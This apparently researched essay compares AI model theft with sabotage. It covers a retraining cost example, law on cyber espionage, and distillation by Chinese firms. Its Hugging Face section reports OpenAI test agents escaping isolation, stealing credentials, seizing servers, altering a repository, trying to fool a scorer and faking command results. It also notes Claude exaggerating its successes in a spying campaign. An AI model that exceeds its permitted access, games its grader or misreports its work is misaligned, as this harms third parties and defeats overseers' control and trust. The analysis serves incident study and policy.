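The strongest evidence against sabotage is that the intruder never had write access. Finding no changes is weaker evidence, because a search can easily miss poisoned data or a backdoor. Investigators also have to avoid counting the same clue twice. If an intruder became an administrator and then created a new account, the account adds little to the evidence of write access, because any administrator could have created one.

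### An invented example

Suppose an AI developer finds an intruder in the system where it stores checkpoints. Based on past cases, its security team estimates an 80 per cent chance that the intruder only copied data, a 15 per cent chance that they were pre-positioning, and a 5 per cent chance that they tampered with a model. The figures in this example are invented.

The team then discovers that the intruder had write access. It estimates that 30 per cent of copiers would have obtained this access, as would 80 per cent of those pre-positioning and all of those tampering. Multiplying each starting chance by the matching estimate gives 0.24 for copying, 0.12 for pre-positioning and 0.05 for tampering, which add up to 0.41. Dividing each by that total gives new chances of about 59, 29 and 12 per cent.

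Next, the team searches for tampering, using a method that would miss half of all cases, and finds none. This halves the 0.05 to 0.025 and leaves the other two figures unchanged. The chances are now about 62, 31 and 6.5 per cent.

The company could retrain the model for $200 million. Suppose this would remove any tampering, and that using a corrupted model would cost the company $5 billion. Retraining is then worthwhile if the chance of tampering is above 200/5,000, or 4 per cent. At 6.5 per cent, it avoids an expected loss of about $325 million, so the company should retrain even though the model is more than 90 per cent likely to be fine. A spy who changed nothing can therefore make the company spend the same $200 million on retraining as a saboteur would. A hostile state could even do this on purpose by letting the company catch it with write access.

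Retraining was already necessary before the write access was discovered, because the original 5 per cent chance of tampering was above the threshold. Proof that the intruder had only read access would have made retraining unnecessary by reducing that chance to zero.

The conclusion is quite fragile. In the table below, each row changes one assumption and leaves the rest alone.

| Change | Chance of tampering after the search (per cent) | Retraining pays above (per cent) | Retrain? |
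|---|---|---|---|
| None | 6.5 | 4 | Yes |
| Tampering starts at 1 per cent and copying at 84 | 1.3 | 4 | No |
| The search misses only a tenth of tampering | 1.4 | 4 | No |
| 80 per cent of copiers get write access | 3.2 | 4 | No |
| A corrupted model would cost $1 billion | 6.5 | 20 | No |
| Retraining removes tampering only half the time | 6.5 | 8 | No |
| A clean earlier checkpoint cuts the cost to $20 million | 6.5 | 0.4 | Yes |

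A better search is probably the most useful of these changes, because the company can work on it in advance. With the other figures unchanged, a search that caught more than 70 per cent of tampering would make retraining unnecessary whenever it found nothing. With a clean checkpoint, the company still has to redo some training, but the intrusion costs it a tenth as much.

The $5 billion is the hardest figure to defend, because it depends on what people use the model for. The example also ignores the months that retraining would take, which could matter more than the money to a company in a close race. Retraining would not address the 31 per cent chance that the intruder planned to come back. To guard against that, the company would have to rebuild the affected machines and replace its passwords and keys, which costs little enough to be sensible in every row.

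### How OpenAI's agents got into Hugging Face

In July 2026, AI agents broke into Hugging Face, and outside researchers later read the reasoning the agents had written as they worked. Victims almost never get such direct evidence of an intruder's purpose.

OpenAI was running ExploitGym, which tests whether a model can exploit a particular flaw in a piece of software. The model proves it has succeeded by retrieving a hidden string called a flag. OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents, each a copy of a model with its own task and tools, and turned off the safeguards that normally block hacking. Most of the agents in the later attack ran on an internal research model that the company had trained to be highly persistent. OpenAI says in its technical report on the incident that no model has ever solved 198 of the test's 898 tasks. Some of them are probably impossible.

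OpenAI meant to isolate the agents from the internet and from one another, but it let them install software from an internal package store called Artifactory. One agent with an impossible task found that it could create folders there whose names other agents could read, so it asked for help in a folder name. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) investigated the incident for METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models. Their report, *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, found that about 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files in this way.

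Agents also exploited flaws in Artifactory to reach the internet. On 10 July one of them found Hugging Face users' login credentials in a public dataset and shared them. Early the next day it uploaded a dataset designed to make Hugging Face's servers reveal private files, including credentials for the company's own systems. That afternoon another agent got a server to run its commands, and hundreds joined in. Within 13 hours of first running code on a server, they had administrator-level access to several groups of machines.

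About 700 agents took part. They ran code on 41 servers, downloaded four private code repositories and copied private data, including a 731-megabyte file from CyberGym, a similar hacking test. On 13 July they also altered a private repository and proposed merging the change into the main code. Nobody merged it, and Hugging Face locked the agents out that day.

OpenAI did not know at first that its own agents were responsible. On 17 July, the day after Hugging Face announced the break-in, OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a customer to ask whether the intruder had reached its data. Two days later, a security alert led OpenAI staff to investigate the test, and on 20 July they found Hugging Face credentials in an outside account that the agents had used for storage. Hugging Face had already replaced two of those credentials, and its investigators had found the same account and the name of an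 OpenAI server. OpenAI told the public on 21 July.

### What the victim could have concluded

Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on 16 July, describes what the company knew before this explanation. An autonomous agent system had reached internal datasets and credentials. The company did not know which model powered the system and suggested no motive. It had found no tampering with public models or datasets and had verified that its software packages were clean.

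The full record contains evidence for all three purposes. The private data and code repositories point to copying. The evidence for pre-positioning is at least as strong. The agents installed a script that checked for new commands every five seconds and used stolen credentials to connect an outside machine to the company's private network. MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *How an OpenAI Agent Breached Hugging Face* reports that the intruder rebuilt its access whenever defenders closed a path. The altered repository looks like attempted tampering. A saboteur would also have had good reason to choose Hugging Face, because so many people download models from it.

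A sensible investigator would probably have considered theft the most likely purpose, followed by preparation for an attack on Hugging Face's users. The scale of the operation and its use of previously unknown flaws might also have suggested that a state was responsible. Few investigators would have considered that the intruder might be trying to pass a test. An investigator who guessed theft would have been roughly right about the act, but wrong about the reason and who was responsible.

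Hugging Face rebuilt the compromised machines, replaced credentials and checked what it distributes to users, which would have been right whichever of these explanations was true.

The speed of the operation makes time a less useful clue. The attackers behind Stuxnet spent months on reconnaissance, while these agents got deep into a company's network in a weekend. They were also noisy. In the Irregular Warfare Initiative's *AI in Cyber Conflict*, the cyber conflict scholar Lennart Maschmeyer says Hugging Face detected them almost instantly because they took 17,600 actions in four days. "Almost instantly" seems too strong, since they had been running commands on its servers since Saturday and did not lose access until Monday. But the noise is some evidence against a patient saboteur, who would want to stay hidden.

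Maschmeyer also points out that agents may do things their handlers never intended, such as attacking a supplier of the organisation they were told to break into. If a government sent agents to copy a model and they damaged it in the process, the victim would find real evidence of tampering and could easily misjudge what the government wanted.

### Why the agents did it

The companies and METR agree on most of what the agents did but disagree about why they did it. *More on the OpenAI Agent's Attack on Hugging Face* (Schneier, 2026) quotes the victim's later analysis, which describes the whole intrusion as an attempt to steal the test's solutions. OpenAI gives much the same explanation.

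Wijk and colleagues think the agents' main aim was to learn how to fool the scorer, the program that marks the test, rather than to steal answers. Within hours of setting up their message board, the agents had worked out how to calculate the flag for any task. But they had read the paper describing ExploitGym and expected the scorer to check the record of their work and reject any flag not obtained by the intended route. They hoped that records of other test runs on Hugging Face would show how the scorer worked. OpenAI had not included any such check, so the agents could have submitted their calculated flags and received full marks without touching Hugging Face.

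This account is more convincing than OpenAI's because it explains why agents that already had the flags kept going. It also shows that one intrusion can have several purposes. An agent that coordinated much of the cheating tried to find out whether Hugging Face's systems supplied the programs the agents had to attack, so that the agents could replace those programs with easier versions. It found no such connection, but if it had, an operation that mostly gathered information might have turned into tampering.

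Fortune (2026) quotes Adrien Carreira, who helped write Hugging Face's analysis, as saying that the agent "wasn't trying to break things". That seems to describe most of the activity fairly. Fortune also suggests that the models may not have thought they were cheating. METR's evidence suggests otherwise, since the agents' reasoning showed that they recognised the attack as unethical and outside their task.

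Even this evidence has limits. METR's team had about 1,300 transcripts, most of them very long, and only six days at OpenAI's offices, so they relied on GPT-5.6 Sol to do much of the reading. It was one of the two models involved in the attack, and they could not rule out that it had misled them. In about 7 per cent of the transcripts, an agent had faked the result of a command, though the researchers found only small, obvious tests of the technique. Few victims will have nearly this much evidence of an intruder's reasoning.

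### GTG-1002 and the limits of attribution

In November 2025 Anthropic reported that a group it called GTG-1002 had used its Claude model for a spying campaign, which Anthropic attributed to the Chinese state. According to a summary of Anthropic's account by the Al Habtoor Research Centre, a think tank, the operators told Claude that it was helping with a standard security audit and split the work into tasks that looked routine. Claude then scanned networks, tested weaknesses and retrieved data, doing up to 90 per cent of the work. Several intrusions into major companies and government bodies succeeded.

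Anthropic could read the operators' instructions, so it had better evidence of purpose than most victims do. Asking a model to find and retrieve valuable data is good evidence of espionage. But Anthropic could see only what passed through its own service, so it would have no record if the operators later used the same access by hand or with another company's model. Claude also sometimes exaggerated its successes, so its record of the campaign needed checking.

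The instructions are much weaker evidence of who was behind the campaign. Someone working for a Chinese agency, a contractor or a criminal group might have typed the same instructions. Investigators often recognise hackers by their coding style, language and working habits, and the Al Habtoor Research Centre argues that AI removes many of these clues by doing the work in a standard way. Anthropic may have had good evidence from account records, but it did not publish the technical details that outsiders would need to check its conclusion. It also competes with Chinese developers and has supported tighter limits on chip exports to China. These interests are a reason to want independent confirmation, though they do not make its conclusion wrong.

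China denied responsibility. The Al Habtoor Research Centre quotes a spokesman for China's embassy in Washington, who said that such attacks were hard to trace and that the Americans were using the subject to "smear and slander" his country. He was right that they are hard to trace, but the denial is almost worthless as evidence because China would have issued one whether or not it was involved.

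Hugging Face learned who had broken in because OpenAI compared records with it. The organisations that GTG-1002 attacked are unlikely to get the same help from the Chinese government.

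## Where the law draws the line

Once a government has decided who was in a developer's network and why, it still has to work out how it may lawfully respond. International lawyers mainly ask what harm the operation did and whether it coerced the victim state. Prosecutors and diplomats also ask who was meant to benefit. None of these questions corresponds exactly to the technical difference between copying a model and changing it.

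### From sovereignty to armed attack

Four thresholds matter in international law, and the victim state's options grow as an operation crosses them. The lowest is sovereignty, a state's authority over its own territory. If one state violates another's sovereignty, the victim may take countermeasures, which are otherwise unlawful acts meant to make the offender stop, such as disrupting its servers. If the operation broke no rule, the victim can only respond in ways that were lawful anyway, such as expelling diplomats or imposing sanctions.

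The next threshold is prohibited intervention. The International Court of Justice described this in 1986, in a case about American support for rebels in Nicaragua, as coercing a state over matters it is entitled to decide freely, such as its economic system or foreign policy. The court did not define coercion. According to Cyber Law Toolkit's *Prohibition of intervention*, some lawyers think an operation must push the victim state into behaving differently, while others think it is enough to take away the state's control over the matter, as when hackers change the result of an election. Both groups require intent.

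The UN Charter prohibits the use of force, which is more serious than intervention. A cyber operation is usually thought to count as force if its consequences resemble those of a physical attack. *From Silent Infiltration to Strategic Risk* (Iheuwa, 2025) lists some of the factors lawyers weigh, including how severe, immediate, direct and measurable the effects are and whether the operation has a military character.

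A state may use force in self-defence only against an armed attack, the gravest form of force, and its response must be necessary and proportionate. Citing the US military's law of war manual, Cyber Law Toolkit's *Scenario 03* notes a minority view that any illegal use of force may be enough. States may also act against an imminent armed attack, but the traditional test, from a 19th-century dispute over a ship called the *Caroline*, requires a threat so urgent that it leaves "no moment for deliberation".

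Governments have done little to make these thresholds more exact. A UN working group spent five years on the subject and finished in July 2025 without adding any rules. According to The National (2026), the group dropped a proposed sentence on when a cyber operation amounts to force after some states objected.

### The Tallinn Manual on espionage

The best-known attempt to apply these rules to computers is the Tallinn Manual 2.0, which a group of legal experts wrote at the invitation of a NATO-accredited centre in Estonia. Jensen (2018), who took part, describes the process in *The Tallinn Manual 2.0*. The experts had to agree unanimously on each rule and recorded their disagreements in a commentary. More than 50 states took part in meetings to discuss the draft, but the Manual is only the experts' opinion of what the law was in 2016.

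The experts concluded that peacetime cyber espionage does not in itself violate international law, although the method used might. According to Cyber Law Toolkit's *Peacetime cyber espionage*, most of them thought a spying purpose does not excuse an otherwise unlawful method, while a minority would have made an exception for some operations. If a thief crashed a training run while copying from it, the majority would therefore judge the crash as they would any other damage.

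Whether spying breaks international law can depend more on the spy's method than on what the spy takes. Most of the experts thought that a state violates another's sovereignty if its agent spies on a computer while physically in the country. On this view, a state would break international law if its agent copied a checkpoint onto a USB stick inside a Californian data centre, but might not if the agent hacked in from abroad and copied the same file.

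### Three views of sovereignty

States disagree most about the lowest threshold. Kurosaki (2026), in *The AI Sovereignty Paradox*, sorts states into three camps and asks how each would treat stolen weights and poisoned training data.

France and the African Union hold that unauthorised access to a country's systems is a violation whatever its effects. The Cyber Law Toolkit quotes the French standard as "any unauthorised penetration" by a state. Under this rule, the intrusion is unlawful from the moment of entry, whether the intruder copies a model's weights or corrupts them.

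The Tallinn experts and most Western states look for physical damage, a loss of functionality, or interference with the work of government. Theft of weights has none of these effects, because the developer's model keeps working. Poisoned data is harder to classify. A model with a backdoor is arguably already impaired, but Kurosaki points out that nobody can demonstrate the impairment until it appears, perhaps years later.

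Britain does not accept sovereignty as a separate rule for cyber operations, and the United States has avoided committing itself. In 2021 the American government said that remote operations on another state's territory can sometimes violate international law but are not absolutely prohibited. Both countries run large spying operations abroad, so a strict rule would constrain them considerably. Kurosaki sees a paradox in their now wanting to protect AI models from the kind of intrusion their legal positions permit.

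Jensen thinks the meaning of sovereignty should depend on how states behave in each domain. For example, foreign satellites may pass over a country freely, but foreign aircraft may not. He thinks states have so far tolerated cyber operations on each other's territory as long as the operations do not interfere with inherently governmental functions. This version of the rule would probably give a private company's training run little protection.

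### Corn and Jensen on poisoning China's data

Jensen later applied this body of law to AI sabotage with Gary Corn, a former senior legal adviser at US Cyber Command. In *“Attacking” Big Data*, Corn and Jensen (2023) consider whether the United States could lawfully hold back Chinese AI by corrupting its training data. They conclude that a carefully designed operation might break no international rule, and also summarise this view in Articles of War's *Lieber Studies Big Data Volume*. They add that they are "not advocating for such actions".

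They argue that the United States could not justify sabotaging China's AI research as self-defence, because the research is extremely unlikely to count as an imminent armed attack. In most cases the United States could not call the sabotage a countermeasure either, because the research is not an unlawful intervention. The sabotage would therefore have to be lawful in its own right. This seems correct, and it applies equally to a Chinese operation against an American training run.

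Corn and Jensen next argue that no rule prohibits sabotage as such, just as no rule prohibits espionage. They cite a long history of peacetime sabotage, including Germany's destruction of munitions in New York harbour in 1916, before the United States entered the First World War. This history is poor evidence that sabotage is lawful, because an international commission later held Germany liable for the explosion, and states usually deny committing sabotage. As Kurosaki explains in another context, a rule loses force when states claim a right to break it, but not when they break it in secret. But Corn and Jensen's argument doesn't need the history, because it depends mainly on whether poisoning breaks one of the specific rules.

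Poisoning a rival's training data is unlikely to count as a use of force. Many lawyers argue that Stuxnet was one, though no state has said so, but Stuxnet broke machines, while poisoned data would usually only make a model worse. Lawyers also consider how quickly the damage appears and how easily it can be measured, so a saboteur who causes slow damage that is hard to measure is less likely to be seen as using force.

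The argument is weaker if the poisoned data spreads beyond its target. Samuel White, a researcher at the National University of Singapore, points out in Articles of War's *Year Ahead 2026* (2026) that military and civilian organisations share and reuse datasets, so an attack on a weapon could also affect a humanitarian system. If people died as a result, many lawyers would probably call the operation a use of force. An attacker who poisons public data has little control over who trains on it, whereas Corn and Jensen have "precision tools" in mind.

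The most difficult step concerns intervention. Corn and Jensen say that the test is the intended outcome, and that corrupting data may be coercive if the United States intends "to dictate China's actions or deprive it of some protected prerogative". Secret sabotage would rarely dictate a government's actions, because the government cannot comply with a demand it never received. It is much less clear whether sabotage deprives China of a prerogative. A state is surely entitled to decide whether to develop AI, and the purpose of the operation would be to make that decision less effective.

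China would arguably still be free to pursue AI, but would do it less well. Kurosaki takes roughly this view when he concludes that poisoning falls outside Britain's version of the rule. American limits on chip exports are another reason for caution, because they are also meant to slow Chinese technology. If holding back a rival's AI industry were coercive in itself, those limits might be unlawful too, and few Western governments would accept that. Corn and Jensen are probably right that some poisoning would fall outside the rule, but the operations most likely to do so have modest aims and are the least useful.

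Their test is also hard for a victim to apply. The altered files could be identical whether the United States wanted to delay a product, weaken a weapon or pressure the government, but the legal answer could depend on which purpose it had.

Finally, the argument depends on which view of sovereignty one accepts. *Sovereignty in the Age of Cyber* (2017), which Corn co-wrote, takes a permissive view, arguing that there is too little evidence that sovereignty works as an independent rule for cyber operations. France and the African Union hold that it does. If they are right, an American agency that broke into a Chinese company's network to poison its data would violate China's sovereignty by breaking in, even before it changed any files.

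### Where a lower line might go

Kurosaki thinks a rule against unauthorised access fits AI best, because it applies at the moment of intrusion and does not depend on effects that nobody can prove. He does not go as far as urging the United States to adopt it. The rule would also miss some sabotage. He cites research showing that an attacker could have poisoned parts of major training datasets for $60 by buying expired web addresses that the datasets still pointed to. Buying those addresses involves no break-in, so an access rule would not prohibit this way of corrupting a model, even though it would prohibit a harmless look around a developer's network.

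Iheuwa, a law student and former state prosecutor in Nigeria, is more concerned with pre-positioning. He notes that most people would treat a bomb hidden in a power plant as an imminent attack, while lawyers treat dormant malware in the same plant as mere intrusion or espionage. He would classify infiltrating nuclear command systems, national grids or water purification plants as a use of force, even if nothing further happened. The comparison with a bomb is imperfect because hidden access, unlike a bomb, is often useful for spying. Iheuwa keeps his list short to avoid classifying ordinary espionage as force, and it does not include AI developers.

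White looks instead to the Martens Clause, a principle in the laws of war that people keep some basic protection in cases treaties do not cover. He wants to use it to argue for restraint before a conflict starts, when most data poisoning would take place. He admits that many lawyers think the clause applies only in war, and that it would not supply detailed rules.

### The 2015 understanding

In September 2015, Presidents Barack Obama and Xi Jinping announced that neither government would conduct or knowingly support cyber theft of trade secrets to give its companies a competitive advantage. The G20 countries endorsed a similar principle two months later. These were political promises, and according to the Cyber Law Toolkit, the prevailing view is that general international law still does not ban economic cyber espionage. By late 2018, American officials were accusing China of breaking its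 promise.

The understanding is narrow. It leaves governments free to spy for national security, and it does not mention sabotage. It also does not cover a bribed employee who carries documents out of the building, because that theft is not done by computer.

The legal distinction between spying for national security and spying for commercial gain is easiest to apply when a stolen file has an obvious use. A fighter jet's plans mostly interest air forces, and a solar company's price list mostly interests its competitors. A frontier model's weights have both military and commercial uses, so a government that stole them could say, perhaps truthfully, that it wanted them for defence. If it later gave a copy to a domestic company, the victim would have to show that the government had intended to do this when it stole the weights.

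American policy has made this defence easier. In January 2025 the United States put the weights of advanced models under export controls on national security grounds, though it withdrew the rule that May. Kurosaki treats such measures as a sign that the United States now regards stealing weights as wrongful. But firmly describing weights as a military asset also makes it easier for China to describe their theft as ordinary military espionage, which the 2015 promise allows.

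### American and Chinese criminal law

Domestic prosecutors have clearer rules. In the United States, stealing trade secrets is a crime, with a maximum sentence of 10 years, if the thief intends to benefit someone other than the owner and knows that the owner will suffer. The same theft becomes economic espionage, with a maximum of 15 years, if the thief intends or knows that it will benefit a foreign government or a body or agent acting for one. The judge found this element missing in Linwei Ding's case.

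The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act makes it a crime to obtain information by accessing a computer without permission, and a separate crime to intentionally damage a computer. Congress defined damage as any impairment to the integrity or availability of data or systems, so secretly altering a checkpoint counts even if the model still runs, but copying it does not. This division is much closer to the technical distinction between espionage and sabotage than anything in international law.

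The distinction also helps with insiders. In *Van Buren v. United States* (2021), the Supreme Court held that people who look up information they are entitled to see do not exceed their authorised access merely because their purpose is improper. An engineer who copies designs his job allows him to read may therefore be guilty of stealing trade secrets but probably not of illegal access. If he deliberately corrupts a training run, his authorised access is no defence, because the company never authorised the damage.

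In China's Criminal Law, the corresponding offences are article 219, which covers the theft of trade secrets, and article 219-1, in force since 2021, which covers stealing or supplying them for any organisation or person outside the country. The recipient does not have to be a government. If American law had worked this way, prosecutors would not have needed to connect Ding's start-up to the Chinese government.

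Article 285 prohibits illegally obtaining data from a computer or taking control of it. For systems used in state affairs, national defence or advanced science and technology, breaking in is itself an offence, although it is unclear whether a private AI company's systems would qualify. Article 286 covers deleting or altering data or disrupting a system, but only if the consequences are serious. A prosecutor might struggle to prove serious consequences if the saboteur had made a model only slightly worse.

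China's Counter-Espionage Law, revised in 2023, counts intruding into, attacking, controlling or destroying networks as espionage when foreign spies or their partners target state bodies, critical infrastructure or organisations that handle secrets. Chinese officials could therefore correctly accuse someone of espionage for an act that Americans would call sabotage.

### Whether a victim may hack back

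An American company that finds an intruder may watch what happens on its own network, block the intruder and replace its passwords. It may not break into the intruder's computer to investigate or to delete what was stolen. The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act has an exception for authorised police and intelligence work but none for victims. Members of Congress proposed one in 2017 and again in 2019. It would have let victims enter an attacker's system for certain purposes, provided that they did not destroy other people's information, but neither bill passed. China's Cybersecurity Law also prohibits intrusion into other people's networks, so an American company that broke into a server in Shanghai would risk prosecution in both countries. (Giving deliberately spoiled answers to someone who is copying a model through its API raises different issues, because the company does not enter anyone else's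 system.)

A developer that hacks back may break into the wrong computers, because attackers often work through machines that belong to someone else. If Hugging Face had hacked back in July 2026, it could easily have broken into the systems of OpenAI or of an uninvolved company whose service the agents were using. The ban on hacking back can still seem unfair to a developer that can identify the server holding its stolen weights, since deleting them quickly might prevent a great deal of harm if the thief has not made another copy. The developer can ask the police or an intelligence agency to act instead, but that may take longer than the thief needs to move the file.

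### One intrusion under all these rules

Suppose hackers working for China's government break into an American developer's network from abroad, copy a model's weights and leave behind a hidden administrator account that they do not use. The table below sets out the likely legal position.

| Rule | Copying the weights | Leaving the hidden account |
|---|---|---|
| Sovereignty, on the French view | Violation | Violation |
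| Sovereignty, on the Tallinn view | Probably no violation | Probably none until something stops working |
| Prohibited intervention | Probably not | Probably not, unless China uses it to make a demand |
| Use of force or armed attack | No | No, on the usual view |
| 2015 understanding | Breach if the aim was to help Chinese companies | Breach only if it supports more thefts of that kind |
| US criminal law | Illegal access and theft of trade secrets; economic espionage if prosecutors prove the benefit to China | Illegal access, and arguably damage to the system's integrity |

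If the victim were Chinese and the hackers American, Chinese prosecutors could charge them with stealing trade secrets for a foreign recipient and with illegally controlling a computer system.

The hidden account is probably the more worrying part for the developer, but it adds almost nothing to the case under international law. Pre-positioning often presents this problem. The European think tank interface describes campaigns like Volt Typhoon as more aggressive than political espionage but still below armed conflict, and notes that international law may not permit the victims to take countermeasures. Under its own stated view of the law, the United States could indict the hackers and impose sanctions, but would have no clear basis for a countermeasure.

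The legal position would change if China threatened to destroy the model unless the American government stopped a training programme. That would be an attempt to coerce a state over its own policy, and many lawyers would call it prohibited intervention even if nobody touched the account again. If the hackers instead logged in quietly and altered one checkpoint, an American prosecutor could charge them with damage that same day, but an international lawyer following the Tallinn approach would have to wait to see whether the model had lost any functionality.

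## Distillation, spoiled answers and retaliation between companies

Most of these rules assume that somebody broke in. But a company can copy part of what a model does without breaking in, by opening accounts with the developer's public service, asking millions of questions and training its own model on the answers. In 2026 this practice, called distillation, became one of the American developers' loudest complaints about their Chinese competitors. It also gives the developer an unusual way to retaliate, because the copier trains on whatever answers it receives and the developer could damage the copy by giving bad ones.

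### What a copier gets

Distillation is also a normal way to train a model. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) says that frontier developers routinely use a strong model of their own, the teacher, to train a cheaper one, the student, for customers. Outsiders also distill frontier models. According to The Straits Times' *China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals*, researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University selected about 5,000 answers from OpenAI's o1 model in 2024 and translated them with a smaller OpenAI model. They then used the resulting 10,750 bilingual examples to further train a model from Alibaba's Qwen family.

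Distillation does not give the student the teacher's weights or training methods, and it cannot pass on all of the teacher's abilities. The student's developer still needs a good base model and the computing power to train it. Copiers particularly want the teacher's written reasoning, because it shows the student how to reach an answer, but American developers often hide or summarise it. A copier can also use the teacher to write practice problems or mark the student's work.

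Anthropic argues that the teacher's safeguards do not carry over to the student model, which could therefore gain dangerous abilities without them. The company copying the model could add its own safeguards, but it may not.

Distillation is not obviously espionage, because a model's ordinary answers are hardly secret when any paying customer can read them. Collecting them to train a competitor does break OpenAI's and Anthropic's terms of service, and doing it through fake accounts and stolen credit cards is fraud. Extracting reasoning that the developer has deliberately hidden is easier to call espionage. Just Security's *The Case for Imposing Costs on China’s AI Distillation Campaigns* argues that the United States should punish the copiers, but calls it a novel legal question whether model outputs collected in such campaigns are trade secrets.

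### What Anthropic counted

In February 2026 Anthropic accused three Chinese companies of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to generate over 16 million exchanges (a request and the model's reply) with its Claude models. It attributed over 13 million to MiniMax, 3.4 million to Moonshot and 150,000 to DeepSeek. Anthropic does not sell Claude in China, so the companies allegedly got access through resellers that run large networks of accounts.

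Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI*, published in September 2026, accuses seven Chinese companies and gives much larger numbers. The daily averages below are its totals divided by the number of days.

| Company | Period in 2026 | Exchanges | Average per day |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | May to July | 151 million | 1.6 million |
| Moonshot | May to July | 23 million | 250,000 |
| DeepSeek | 14 days in July | 12.1 million | 860,000 |
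| Zhipu (Z.ai) | 17 days in June and July | 3.4 million | 200,000 |
| Xiaomi | 20 days in March and April | 400,000 | 20,000 |

Anthropic gives no totals for SenseTime or MiniMax. It says that SenseTime bought recorded conversations from data vendors and that MiniMax set up its own reseller through a shell company.

Public accusation does not seem to have discouraged Alibaba. *Anthropic says Alibaba illicitly extracted Claude AI model capabilities* (Freifeld, 2026) reported on a letter in which Anthropic counted 28.8 million exchanges between 22 April and 5 June, or about 640,000 a day. If that figure and the September total are both right, Alibaba averaged at least 2.2 million a day from 6 June to the end of July. Either the traffic more than tripled around the time of the accusation, or Anthropic later attributed to Alibaba traffic that it had missed in the earlier count.

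The counts are probably the most reliable part of these allegations, because Anthropic runs the service and keeps the records. Identifying who sent the requests takes more inference. Anthropic says it used network addresses, shared payment methods and details attached to the requests, some of which matched the public profiles of senior Moonshot staff. This is good evidence if accurate, but outsiders can't check it. Lin reports in *US Curbs On Overseas Computing Could Delay Flagship Chinese SI Models* that OpenAI has separately linked an attempt to extract its models' hidden reasoning to people associated with Moonshot.

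On 8 September the NSA, CISA and the FBI published a joint advisory naming six companies. Five also appear in Anthropic's September report, and the sixth is StepFun. The agencies say the six have taken billions of tokens from Claude and from models made by OpenAI, Google and xAI since late 2024. The advisory covers three developers besides Anthropic, so it does more than repeat Anthropic's complaint, but it isn't fully independent of that complaint because Anthropic says it shares its findings with the authorities.

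The agencies say the campaigns ran "likely with Chinese government awareness". The Next Web's *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms* points out that knowing about the campaigns is not the same as directing them. If a government only knows that its companies are copying, the copying is commercial competition that it tolerates rather than a state operation.

### What the companies gave away

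Distillation also sends information to the company that owns the teacher model. Anthropic says that Moonshot and DeepSeek secretly forwarded some of their customers' requests to Claude, showed the customers Claude's replies and saved exchanges for training. One person, probably linked to the Chinese armed forces, submitted footage from hundreds of cameras in Chengdu to find out whether somebody was behaving abnormally. They thought they were using Moonshot's Kimi model, but Anthropic received the request. DeepSeek allegedly forwarded working passwords for a Russian government database.

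The copiers also revealed their plans through their questions. Anthropic caught MiniMax's campaign before MiniMax had released the model it was training, and when Anthropic launched a new model of its own, MiniMax moved nearly half its traffic to that model within 24 hours. Anthropic, an American company, thus learned a good deal about its competitors, and about Chinese and Russian security work, without breaking into any systems.

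### How much the copiers gained

The number of exchanges is a poor measure of how much a company benefited. An exchange may contain a one-line question or a long programming task, and it may never be used in training. Zhipu used most of its exchanges over one ten-day period to clean up reasoning it had already collected. Press reports can also make the counts less clear. NDTV Profit's *China Probes AI Startups DeepSeek, Moonshot Over Claude Data Routing, Breaches* describes all 12.1 million of DeepSeek's exchanges as rerouted, whereas Anthropic gives that number as the total it attributes to DeepSeek.

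Anthropic says that in its own research, distillation produced significant improvements with fewer exchanges than these companies collected, though its report gives no figures. This is easy to believe for particular skills, but it is much less clear that distillation explains how close Chinese models have come to American ones. An American official told Reuters that it was the main reason, while two people familiar with Chinese developers' work said that engineering, algorithms, data and model design had also contributed.

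The advisory goes further, describing distillation as "the core—not merely a supplement" of the companies' development strategy, as quoted by CyberScoop. If this refers to the whole of a model's training, it is hard to reconcile with the quantities involved, because billions of tokens are a lot for post-training but very little for building a model from scratch. The 13-billion-parameter models in Souly and colleagues' poisoning experiments, small by current standards, were each trained on 260 billion tokens.

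The agencies make a stronger case about DeepSeek's claim that training one of its models cost only $5.6 million. They say the figure excludes the cost of data obtained by distillation. That may well be true, but nobody has published an estimate of what that data would have cost to produce independently.

Perhaps the best evidence that companies benefit from copying is a delay at Zhipu after copying became harder. The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026) reports that Zhipu missed its November date for GLM-5.5, its next flagship, and that one person familiar with the matter partly blamed better safeguards against distillation. If those safeguards contributed to the delay, Zhipu must have been gaining something from copying. But this is one anonymous source giving one of several causes, and Zhipu released another improved model,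 GLM-5.4, that same month. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution said that these safeguards mostly affect updates between major releases, while shortages of computing power hurt the large training runs behind new flagships.

The dispute over Moonshot's Kimi K3 shows how little outsiders can establish from a finished model. In July, American officials suggested that the model owed its success to distillation. *AI experts blast US claims of ‘IP theft’ by Moonshot’s Kimi K3* (Shen, 2026) reports that several researchers objected, saying there was no evidence. Moonshot credits changes to the model's architecture. Both explanations could be partly true, because a company can improve its architecture and also copy another model's answers.

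### The Chinese replies

China's Commerce Ministry answered the advisory the next day. According to the translation in The National Law Review's *China’s Commerce Ministry Rejects U.S. Accusations of “Industrial-Scale” AI Distillation*, a spokesperson called the accusations baseless and said distillation is a neutral technique. The spokesperson also said that American companies extensively distil Chinese models, and objected to security agencies siding with private businesses. The spokesperson warned that China "will resolutely take countermeasures" if the United States uses distillation as a pretext to suppress Chinese AI companies. The ministry had already promised "all necessary measures" in July, according to Global Times' *China slams US’ planned probe, sanctions against Chinese AI firms* (2026).

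The charge of double standards is partly fair. American developers trained on enormous amounts of other people's writing, often without permission, and Fortune (2026) discussed Anthropic's complaint alongside the $1.5 billion the company had agreed to pay to settle a copyright case. The comparison with American distillation of Chinese models is weaker. The ministry says China shares those models openly, so an American company does not need thousands of false identities to use them. The ministry's reply also does not specifically address the fake accounts, which are the worst part of the allegation.

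None of the six companies answered The Next Web's questions about the advisory, and Moonshot declined to comment on Anthropic's September report, according to NDTV Profit's *Moonshot Secretly Routed User Requests Through Claude, Anthropic Says*. Their silence is weak evidence of guilt. A company that admitted copying would invite sanctions, and one that admitted forwarding its customers' requests could get into trouble in China. NDTV Profit, citing The Information, reports that China has opened investigations into DeepSeek and Moonshot over such forwarding.

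### What the advisory recommends

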